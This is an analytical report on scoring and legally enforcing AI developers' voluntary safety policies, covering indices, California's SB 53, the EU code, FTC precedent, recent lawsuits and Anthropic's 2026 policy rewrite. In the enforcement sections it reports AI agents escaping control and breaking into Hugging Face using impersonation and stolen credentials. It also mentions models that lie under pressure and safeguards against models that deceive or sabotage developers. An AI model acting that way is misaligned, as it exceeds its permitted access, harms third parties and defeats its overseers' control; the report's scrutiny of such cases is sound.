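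Scorecards may help campaigners more than they help customers. Wang and colleagues cite a study of an older index, which has graded technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights since 2015. Based on interviews with people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, the study found that the index gave social movements clear, newsworthy information. Before campaigners can quote a company's promises back to it, someone has to compare those promises with its record.

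### Whether a poor mark changes anything

The best evidence that a scorecard can change what AI developers do comes from the transparency index. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in the first edition, in 2023, to 58 in the second. For the second edition, the researchers asked companies to send in reports, and 14 did. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 questions, and every company that appeared in both editions published something new. Some set up internal procedures for answering.

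This was a real change of conduct, since the index measures disclosure. But some of the new information was easy to give, such as several companies' explanations that they used no human labour to create their training data. The improvement also didn't last. In 2025 the average fell to 41, Meta's score halved, and the researchers had to gather the evidence themselves for six companies, including Anthropic. The 2025 edition used different questions, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable, but some companies had stopped publishing things they had disclosed a year earlier. Even AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, no longer disclosed its training compute, energy use or carbon emissions.

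MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) reported that SaferAI had raised Meta's score from 14% to 22% in a year. In the Future of Life Institute's index, Meta climbed from sixth place to fourth between December 2025 and July 2026, helped by a more detailed safety framework. These improvements are mostly changes to documents, and Meta may have made them because laws in Europe and the United States were about to require them. The index's reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticising it.

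xAI reacted to scrutiny in the opposite way. It had answered the institute's questionnaire before, but did not in 2026, and its score fell to 0.65 from 1.23 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) of the previous July. It could stay silent because AI developers have no accreditor that makes them all report the same figures.

Over the same year Anthropic's score went from 2.64 to 2.66, although it had dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if it could not meet its safety standards. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but it hardly affected the overall score, which averaged that subject with five others. A company that cares about its overall grade therefore risks little by withdrawing one important promise. In November more than a thousand people signed a statement calling Anthropic unsafe, a criticism that was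 harder to miss because it was not averaged with other scores.

There is no public evidence that a poor grade has led an AI developer to delay a model or add a safeguard. Outsiders had their clearest success with an AI developer when an article by the journalist Kelsey Piper led OpenAI to release former staff from its exit agreements. She described a specific practice and had documents to prove it, and OpenAI could fix the problem easily.

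### Catching a company out

Campaigners can also follow individual releases. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, keeps a public tracker of changes to developers' safety policies and apparent breaches of them. Gallagher describes several cases from it in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, Gemini's mode for hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In its framework, Google promises new safety evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". When the Midas Project, a campaign group, asked about this, a Google spokesperson said the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied. Asked again, the company said it had done additional evaluations. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, which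 suggested to the campaigners that Deep Think had already been running on a new model.

The campaigners had spotted a possible breach from a published test score, without any inside access. But they couldn't find out which model Google had used, what the additional evaluations covered or when Google did them. Google may also have been due to publish the documentation that week even if nobody had asked.

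In another case, xAI had written that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. That may be a coincidence, or xAI may have adjusted the model until it just passed, like the plants in Gujarat whose reported pollution fell barely below the limit. The breach was easy to see because the limit was a number. By contrast, when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards its framework required, OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and nobody had the authority to settle the argument.

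### What outsiders cannot verify

Outsiders can test a released model, and the Future of Life Institute uses several such tests. For most of what happens inside a company, the institute has to assume that official reports are true, which it calls "a significant limitation given the high stakes". It doesn't grade how much companies spend on protecting their model weights, because companies rarely disclose this.

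The July 2026 index listed Anthropic's classifiers among the industry's constructive efforts. The institute had stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, and Anthropic disclosed only in August that the classifiers had been off for its contractors, so the seven experts could not have marked the company down for this.

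## When law makes a voluntary policy enforceable

A campaign group like the Midas Project can accuse a company of breaking its own safety framework, but it can't make the company hand over its records or explain itself to a judge. California's attorney general can try to do both, and since 1 January 2026 he has also been able to seek a penalty from a large AI developer that doesn't follow its own framework.

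California's law is the most direct way to make a voluntary policy binding. The European Union instead imposes a general duty and leaves the detail to a code that companies can sign. In the United States, a company that misleads the public about its safety practices may also break consumer laws that aren't specific to AI.

### Statutes that hold developers to their own frameworks

California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but only developers with yearly revenue above $500 million have to publish a framework, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The framework must address catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single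 incident. Computing power is easier to measure than danger, but a threshold based on it can miss a capable model that was trained efficiently.

California's *SB 53* requires a large developer to write, implement and "clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework explaining how it sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, protects model weights and manages the risks of models it uses only internally. The developer must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. A developer that fails to do these things, or doesn't follow its own framework, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

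SB 53 specifies what a developer's framework must discuss but lets the developer decide what to promise. A developer might promise in its framework not to release a certain kind of model until its filter blocks 99% of dangerous test questions. If it then releases the model when the filter blocks 95%, the state has a simple case. If the developer had promised only "appropriate" safeguards, the state would have to prove that nobody could reasonably have thought 95% appropriate.

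Anthropic supported the bill but had earlier proposed a narrower offence in *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*. The company suggested making it illegal for a developer to lie about following its framework, so that officials could concentrate on deliberate misconduct. SB 53 forbids misleading statements about this, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. But it also penalises failing to follow the framework, so a developer that openly admits skipping a test its framework requires could still be liable. This stricter rule gives a cautious lawyer a reason to take the test out of the framework.

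The attorney general also has to find out about a breach. An earlier draft of the Act, described by a California Assembly committee, would have required outside audits from 2030, but the final version does not. The state therefore depends on what developers report, what employees disclose and what campaigners notice. Attorney General Bonta's office plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Hirst and Hossain in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*.

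California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York largely followed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

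New York's legislature first passed a stronger version of the RAISE Act, which prohibited a developer from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, regardless of the developer's own policy. The agreement with Hochul removed that rule. The Act now has the same weakness as SB 53, because a developer can reduce its legal obligations by promising less in its policy.

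### A code that gives content to a duty

The EU's AI Act starts from legal duties. Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

But a duty to "assess and mitigate" risk is too general to show engineers what they should do. Independent experts therefore drafted a code of practice with companies, campaigners and governments, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to write a framework, define levels of risk in advance and go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It also agrees to send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model that explains this judgement.

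Signing the EU's code of practice is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs. A signatory can point to the code to show that it is obeying the law, while a company that refuses has to show this some other way. Meta refused to sign in 2025 and xAI signed only the safety chapter, but the Act still covers both. If a signatory ignores the code, the offence is its failure to meet the underlying duty, and its departure from the code is evidence of that failure.

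| | California | New York | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Main duty | Publish a framework and follow it | Much the same | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
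| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |

The main advantage of the European duty over the American laws is that a company can't escape it by writing a weaker policy. The fines are also large enough to matter to a rich company. But the code leaves developers to define acceptable risk, and nobody yet knows how closely the Commission will question their definitions, because it has been able to fine them only since August.

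### Treating a broken promise as deception

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against any "unfair or deceptive" business practice. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that any customer lost money.

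The FTC developed this approach into a way of enforcing voluntary policies in the late 1990s, when Congress had passed no general law on online privacy. Websites had begun to post privacy policies, partly to reassure customers and partly to persuade Congress that it didn't need to act. In an FTC survey in 1998, 14% of commercial sites said anything about how they used personal information. By 2000 the figure was 88%, though the two samples weren't quite comparable.

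In 1998 the FTC brought its first internet privacy case, against GeoCities, which hosted personal web pages. GeoCities had told users that it would not share certain details without their permission, and the FTC alleged that the company had passed them to advertisers. GeoCities settled without admitting this. It had made the promise voluntarily, but the FTC could still treat breaking it as deception.

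A 2002 case against the drug company Eli Lilly took this further. Lilly ran an email service that reminded people to take their medicine, including the antidepressant Prozac. An employee accidentally exposed all 669 subscribers' email addresses in a message to the whole list. Lilly's privacy policy had promised to protect their information, and the FTC argued that this promise was misleading because the company hadn't trained or supervised its staff well enough to keep it. On that reasoning, a company that advertises a safeguard needs a system to make sure it works. An AI developer that promised to filter dangerous conversations might face a similar complaint if somebody switched the filter off by mistake.

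The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It usually negotiates an order, often lasting 20 years, in which the company agrees not to mislead people again and to set up a privacy programme with outside assessments. The FTC can seek penalties if the company breaks the order. Facebook agreed to such an order in 2011, after the FTC accused it of telling users they could keep information private and then making some of it public. In 2019 it paid $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken the order. It also had to create an independent privacy committee on its board.

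Eight years passed between the two settlements, and Facebook's share price rose on the news of the fine. So the process can work and still be too slow and too mild to deter a very profitable company.

There is some evidence that the threat of FTC action changed how companies treated privacy. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed nine corporate privacy officers, who said the threat had helped to turn privacy from a matter of legal paperwork into a risk that senior managers took seriously. But the officers had a professional interest in their work seeming important, and Bamberger and Mulligan chose them because they were leaders in the field. Privacy officers at ordinary companies might have given a different account.

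Companies also learned to promise less. Lawyers took over writing privacy policies, and many policies became long documents that reserved the right to do almost anything with a customer's data. In 2003 California passed a law requiring commercial websites to post a privacy policy and follow it, much as SB 53 does for AI safety, but a site could comply by posting a policy that gave its visitors very little privacy. In 2018 the state added substantial rights for consumers, including the right to have a company delete their data.

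This precedent is also difficult to apply to AI safety for another reason. Someone who gives a website her address has an obvious interest in how the site uses it. It is less clear that someone who pays for ChatGPT chose it because of how OpenAI isolates its experimental models, and the people most at risk from those models may not be customers at all. State laws can help, since California's law against unfair business practices also covers statements likely to deceive the wider public.

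### Enforcement up to December 2026

In February 2026 the Midas Project made the allegation that most directly uses SB 53. It concerned OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company had classified as having High capability in cybersecurity. The campaigners argued that OpenAI had broken Californian law by breaching its own framework (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI believes it complied, and said its safety report for the model had clarified the framework's ambiguous language. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

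The dispute concerned safeguards against a model that deceives its developer or sabotages its work. OpenAI read its framework as requiring these only if the model can also act alone over long periods. The company may always have meant this. But a law that enforces a developer's framework is much weaker if the developer can settle ambiguities in its own favour when it releases a model. A court could decide which reading was right, but this allegation hasn't led to a public case.

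The FTC's investigation is broader. In October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI each a 50-page demand for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and a spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic has warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models. The FTC has not accused either company of breaking a particular promise, but the marketing material and safeguard records it requested would let its staff compare what the companies said with what they did.

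*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI separately on 14 October, using the same outside lawyers and long identical passages in their complaints. Florida had already sued, and its Attorney General accuses OpenAI of falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe while the chatbot encouraged self-harm and violence. These are fairly conventional consumer cases about a product and its users.

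California sued OpenAI on 16 November, after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The suit is about people who may never have used ChatGPT. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, after assuring the public that it kept them under close control. It also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, the company missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped.

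The complaint cites two laws. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state's civil code also lets the attorney general act against a "public nuisance", a legal category more familiar from cases about pollution or blocked roads. Vinyas (2026), in *Vinyas's Shortform*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, sets out how the suit uses them:

- The deception claim rests partly on OpenAI's public statements about the safety of its models, and partly on its agents' use of impersonation and stolen credentials.
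- The unfairness claim is that OpenAI developed very capable models without safeguards to match the risk.
- The nuisance claim is that its agents interfered with other people's property, and that its practices endanger anyone in California with a device connected to the internet.

Neither the complaint's heading nor Vinyas's list of claims includes SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but uses that allegation to argue that the company's public assurances were misleading. The unfairness and nuisance claims could succeed even if OpenAI had never published a safety policy.

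This may be because the older laws suit the facts. To use SB 53, the state would have to compare what OpenAI did with the wording of the company's framework. The Unfair Competition Law lets the state challenge a wider range of conduct in court. The penalty is only $2,500 per violation, but the state is also asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them.

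In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. The court has not yet ruled on the state's allegations.

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office during the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. Outside scrutiny had not produced this admission. METR had to negotiate for access to OpenAI's records, whereas the attorney general could subpoena them. That power is less useful, however, if the state has to sue to get the documents. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state accuses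 OpenAI of obstruction, saying the company responded with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages.

Four days before the state sued, four nonprofit groups had brought a wider case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the companies' statements about danger, such as the Anthropic chief executive's estimate of a 25% chance that AI will go "really, really badly". The groups argue that the companies know their systems are unsafe and have no realistic plan to control them. The groups may first have to show that they lost money or property, which this law requires of private plaintiffs.

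| Action | Legal basis | Part played by a written safety policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Midas Project's allegation, February | SB 53 | Central, since OpenAI allegedly broke its own framework |
| FTC's demands, October | Federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices | Unclear, as the FTC has made no public accusation |
| Eight states' suits, October | Mainly state consumer protection law | Minor, since they are mostly about assurances that ChatGPT was safe |
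| Nonprofits' suit, November | Unfair Competition Law | Minor in its opening argument, which relies on warnings of danger |
| California's suit, November | Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance | Supporting evidence for the deception claim |

So far, law has put a lot of pressure on AI developers, but little of it has come from enforcing a framework as written. The nonprofits' suit could even make companies less frank, because these plaintiffs would have had much less to quote from a developer that had never warned anyone about its models.

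### Anthropic's two documents

A developer can reduce what the law can enforce by writing a compliance document separate from its voluntary policy. In December 2025, two weeks before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework. It was the first major AI company to release such a plan, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic could have named its existing RSP, which had helped inspire the law, as its framework.

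Anthropic's stated reason is that the two documents serve different purposes. The Frontier Compliance Framework is for complying with SB 53 and other legal requirements. The RSP remains voluntary and sets out what Anthropic thinks good practice should be, including where this goes beyond the law or differs from it. Anthropic also wants to be able to revise the RSP as it learns more.

This is a reasonable argument. If a company can be fined for missing a target, its lawyers will want targets it is certain to meet. Anthropic's roadmap of safety goals includes research projects that may well fail, and the company would probably have promised less if failure had been illegal. Companies may be willing to set such goals only if they can keep them out of the legal document.

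The arrangement also means that California can't penalise Anthropic under SB 53 simply for breaking the RSP. When the Act took effect on 1 January, the RSP still implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't keep a model's risks acceptable. That commitment would have become enforceable then if the RSP had been Anthropic's legal framework, although a clause allowing weaker safeguards if competitors lacked them would have made a case difficult. Anthropic dropped the commitment on 24 February.

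Anthropic had said in December that SB 53 would ensure that developers' transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later" (quoted in Wu, 2025, *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law*). That is accurate, but the protection is fairly modest, because a developer may weaken even its legal framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic explained the February change publicly, so SB 53 would probably have made little difference to how the company handled it.

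On some subjects, Anthropic's legal document is broader than its voluntary policy. The Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks and nuclear risks, according to Bloomberg Law. GovAI points out that the RSP has covered neither since February, when Anthropic removed its references to them without explanation. GovAI also notes that Anthropic's new Risk Reports seem to contain much the same information as the quarterly reports that SB 53 requires, though the Risk Reports are public and the quarterly reports go to officials.

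The RSP is still subject to the law despite the separation. SB 53 forbids a developer to mislead people in any document about how it manages catastrophic risk, and consumer law might apply as well. Anthropic could face legal trouble for falsely claiming to have run a test required by the RSP, but probably not for announcing that it had decided not to run it.

OpenAI also has two documents, but its legal one, the Frontier Governance Framework, repeats the voluntary one's central rule on when OpenAI may deploy a model. That gives California more to enforce, at least on paper, though OpenAI still decides which risks are acceptable.

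### When having a policy counts as obeying the law

Even a strict law can fail if officials and judges accept the existence of a safety committee as proof that a company is safe. The sociologist Lauren Edelman, who co-wrote the study of complaint handlers described earlier, found a similar problem in American employment law. She called it *legal endogeneity*. Courts learn what compliance looks like from the organisations the law is supposed to regulate, so those organisations partly determine what the law means.

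The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but said little about what an employer had to do to prevent it. Personnel managers and lawyers filled the gap with antidiscrimination policies, special offices and internal complaint procedures. In *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation* (1999), Edelman, Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger found that personnel journals had told employers a complaint procedure would protect them in court when there was little legal basis for saying so. Partly on this advice, employers adopted the procedures, which came to look like what a responsible employer does, and courts then began to give them weight.

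In 1998 the Supreme Court established a defence for employers in two cases about sexual harassment by supervisors. If the victim hadn't been sacked or demoted, the employer could avoid liability by showing that it had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and that she had unreasonably failed to use the remedies it offered. In practice, this put an employer with a complaint procedure in a much better position than one without.

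In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and four colleagues measured how common this deference was in a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They distinguished between judges who merely mentioned a policy or procedure, those who treated it as relevant, and those who deferred to it. A judge deferred by inferring from the policy's or procedure's existence that the employer hadn't discriminated, without asking whether it worked. All three became more common over the period. Judges deferred most often when the person suing had little power, and when the case depended on something about the employer that nobody could observe directly.

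These findings are troubling given Dobbin's evidence that the share of minority men and women in management fell after employers created complaint procedures. Courts may have been rewarding a structure that didn't help the people it was meant for. But most disputes never reach a written opinion, and those that do may be unusual. Some employers with good procedures presumably did discriminate less, so judges who gave them credit were sometimes right.

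Courts can also consider whether an organisation put its policy into practice. Beth Ann Faragher, who brought one of the 1998 cases, had worked as a lifeguard for the city of Boca Raton, Florida. The city had a policy against sexual harassment but had never given it to its lifeguards or kept track of how their supervisors behaved, so the Supreme Court held that the city could not use the new defence.

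Privacy enforcement has had a similar problem. Facebook's 2011 settlement with the FTC required regular outside assessments, but the one the FTC received from the accounting firm PwC in 2017 was of little use. PwC reported that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively, though the two years it covered included December 2015, when Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained data on its users.

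AI safety seems likely to invite the same kind of deference, because judges can easily see that a developer has a framework, a committee and a responsible officer, but can't observe whether a model is safe. OpenAI (2025) argued for something close to this in a letter about Californian regulation. It asked the state to consider a developer compliant if it signed a parallel set of rules, such as the EU code, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. The company had a fair concern about conflicting requirements. But a signature shows only that a developer has agreed to the rules, and California would have had to trust someone else to check whether the developer followed them.

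California's suit doesn't meet one of Edelman's conditions for deference, because a state attorney general with subpoenas is a much stronger opponent than a single employee. The complaint also gives OpenAI little credit for its policies and portrays it as running unsafe tests despite them. If the case reaches trial, OpenAI can cite its framework, its Safety Advisory Group and its board committee as evidence of reasonable care. The judge would then have to decide how much it matters that agents escaped while all of these were in place.

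## When a rule that had begun to bind is weakened or withdrawn

AI developers write their own safety policies, so they can also rewrite them. A rule may shape a company's conduct for years and then lose its effect. *Re-decoupling* occurs when a rule has begun to shape practice, and then the gap between policy and practice reopens or the organisation removes the rule.

Suppose a hospital requires a second surgeon to approve every risky operation, and its surgeons come to take this seriously. The hospital could undo the change in six ways:

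| Form | In the hospital | At a technology company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeal | It deletes the rule | Google removed its pledge not to develop AI for weapons (2025) |
| Softer wording | "Must approve" becomes "should normally discuss" | Anthropic replaced a detailed list of safeguards with general standards (2024) |
| A moved threshold | An operation now counts as risky at a 20% chance of death, not 10% | Anthropic replaced its first threshold for automated research with a much higher one (2026) |
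| A new exception | Surgeons may skip approval when the hospital is busy | OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model (2025) |
| Loss of the people who applied the rule | The surgeon who arranged the second opinions retires, and nobody takes over | Microsoft dismissed a team that helped designers apply its AI principles (2023) |
| Silent neglect | Surgeons sign each other's forms without reading them | OpenAI promised a safety team a fifth of its computing power, but Fortune reported that the team never got it (2024) |

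Repealing a rule counts as re-decoupling even though it closes the gap between policy and practice. If the hospital deletes the rule and its surgeons go back to deciding alone, they comply perfectly with the rules that remain, so someone who measured only that gap would record an improvement.

A company can use the same six methods to weaken a rule that nobody ever followed. Calling a change re-decoupling therefore requires evidence that the rule had already affected what the company did, and some of the examples in the table may fail that test. OpenAI's promise of computing power probably fails it if the team never received the computing power.

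Outsiders can see that a rule has changed by comparing two versions of the document, but they can't see when a second signature it requires becomes a formality. Critics therefore find it easier to punish a company for repealing a rule than for ignoring it. This gives a company that no longer wants to follow a rule a reason to leave the text unchanged.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

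The best-documented case is version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic publishes every version of the policy, and the ASL-3 safeguards suggest that part of it had begun to bind before version 3.0.

In the October 2024 version, Anthropic publicly promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. That implied a pause if the measures weren't ready. The table compares the rules just before and just after the rewrite.

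| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pausing | Anthropic would pause if it couldn't keep a model's risks acceptable | It would delay a model only in two situations that depend on its competitors |
| Theft of model weights by states | Anthropic would need to guard against it at a later threshold | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| First threshold for automated research | A model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | A model can compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one |
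| Duty at that threshold | Write a case showing that the company had made the risks acceptable | Pursue safety goals and report on them, with the written case now a recommendation |
| Chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | At least the same safeguards, whatever competitors do |
| Public reporting | Reports tied to particular models and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months |

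The commitment to pause had been conditional for some time. GovAI traces the escape clause to a footnote in the 2023 policy that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The October 2024 version widened the clause, so that Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then put serious effort into asking the US government to act.

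So the new exception came sixteen months before the repeal. According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if other developers were lax. Since the 2026 rewrite, it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if other developers strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two narrow situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model that could greatly speed up AI research, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close. It would then delay until it could make a strong argument that the model was safe, or no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, and it would delay until it matched them. Companies keep their best models and safeguards private, so Anthropic may never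 be sure that either situation has arisen.

On security, the old policy pointed towards what the research organisation RAND calls Security Level 4, a standard meant to stop states from stealing model weights. Anthropic had never fully defined its own version. To show how hard such standards are to meet, Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that Security Level 5 is "currently not possible". But Level 5 is one level above the standard Anthropic moved into its recommendations, so this doesn't show that Level 4 was out of reach.

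The timing looks worst for the entry-level researcher threshold. Anthropic removed it in the rewrite, two weeks after announcing on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it. Anthropic had also said then that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

Although a company has an obvious motive to move a line it expects to cross, Anthropic gained little by avoiding this one. Crossing it would not have forced a pause. Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals, and it was already publishing a report on much the same subject for Opus 4.6. The more important change is that Anthropic may now report that the risk is high and carry on, whereas the old rule required it to argue that the risk was acceptable.

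### What it kept and what it added

Anthropic kept every safeguard it already had in place. It also kept the Responsible Scaling Officer, the anonymous reporting channel and the yearly review of procedure.

The main additions were the Risk Reports and the Roadmap of safety goals. Risk Reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, including any that do large-scale autonomous research. Anthropic must acknowledge in the reports when a model poses a significant risk, even if competitors' models make its own contribution look small. If it uses that comparison to justify going ahead, it must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. GovAI knows of no other frontier developer that explains its decisions about internal models in such a structured way.

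Anthropic also promised to make a "significant effort" to match any competitor's safeguard that is clearly better than its own and costs no more to adopt. It did not promise to delay a model while making that effort.

Anthropic went on revising the policy during the spring:

- Version 3.1, in April, settled an ambiguity about what it means to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic chose progress in AI capabilities over the productivity of researchers. This is probably the harder of the two to reach, since progress also depends on computing power. Anthropic also made it explicit that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.
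- Version 3.2, later that month, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust its powers over outside review.
- Version 3.3, in May, changed the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapon. In February it had covered a model that could significantly help, for example, a team of experts with moderate resources. By July it covered a model that could stand in for scarce experts. A model might help such a team a great deal without replacing anyone in it, so this too looks harder to reach.

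Anthropic says the April edits did not significantly change the policy, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on both thresholds that moved, so the revisions weren't hidden. Not all of them weakened the policy. Outside oversight became a little stronger, though two thresholds seem to have become harder to cross. Anthropic also replaced its commitment to pause with a reminder that it could.

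### The argument for dropping the commitment

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If Anthropic stopped development while the others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the best models.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, adds that a pause would probably not persuade anyone else to stop. Others would need convincing evidence of danger, and he expects a long period in which a company can no longer show that its models are safe but can't show that they are dangerous either. Anthropic says it is already in this position on biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but passing isn't enough to establish that the models could help someone make a weapon. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were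 ambiguous, and more powerful models are usually available by the time such a study ends.

Karnofsky thinks that a company that paused in those circumstances would look alarmist, and that some of its competitors would treat the pause as an opportunity. He doesn't rule out that a pause could be right one day, but he doubts that anyone can specify the circumstances in advance. He also thinks the old rule did harm, because it pressured staff to find that models were below the thresholds.

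Karnofsky argues that Anthropic would have set a worse example by keeping the commitment until it got in the way, because other companies would have learned that they could scrap a safety rule as soon as it became inconvenient. He had been pushing for the change since February 2025.

Much of this is persuasive, but it rests on a forecast of how competitors would behave, which Anthropic can't test without pausing. Every other developer can make the same forecast about Anthropic. Anthropic calls the situation a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if everyone held back. But Karnofsky doesn't think of the race as a coordination problem, because he believes some companies would not hold back even if others did. Anthropic has more reason to seek an agreement if its own description is right than if Karnofsky's is.

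Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's assessment, at first reacted rather negatively. They worried that Anthropic was now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that it had given up a way of showing that it thought the danger was real. They became more positive after comparing the alternatives. If Anthropic had kept the commitment, it could have paused and fallen behind, or used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to understate how much its own models added to the danger. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why, which they thought preferable.

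They were also less troubled than other critics because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. That is a reasonable ground for accepting the change, but it implies that the commitment would not have bound the company when it mattered. They still argue that if Anthropic believes only collective action will work, it should be campaigning harder for regulation. They also fear that other developers will copy the retreat but not the new reports.

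### People who had relied on the promise

Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic was right to admit it would not keep the commitment, but he objects that people had made decisions because of it. He collects a lot of evidence that Anthropic's staff had encouraged them to do so.

A critic wrote that the first version of the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic couldn't have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He says some told him they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect the models from state-backed hackers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, accuses Anthropic of using the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried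 about safety, and argue for voluntary rules when governments were more willing to consider strict ones.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded part of this. He wrote that much of the original text and many staff statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments look far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He thought this showed poor judgement and counted himself among those responsible. He agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment, but doubted that it had made regulation less likely.

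Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend the policy, as its defenders point out, and anyone who read it closely could have known. But a promise that its author can cancel at will is worth very little, and it would be odd for staff to defend the policy so fiercely if they understood it that way. Karnofsky himself writes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself, and he says the company is responsible for that impression.

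Most of these critics do not think that Anthropic should have kept its word regardless of the consequences. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and the company was right to abandon it, but also that people should hold it to account for breaking a promise. These views are consistent. A builder who finds that he can't finish a house for the agreed price may be right to say so early, but the family who sold their flat relying on his quote still has a grievance.

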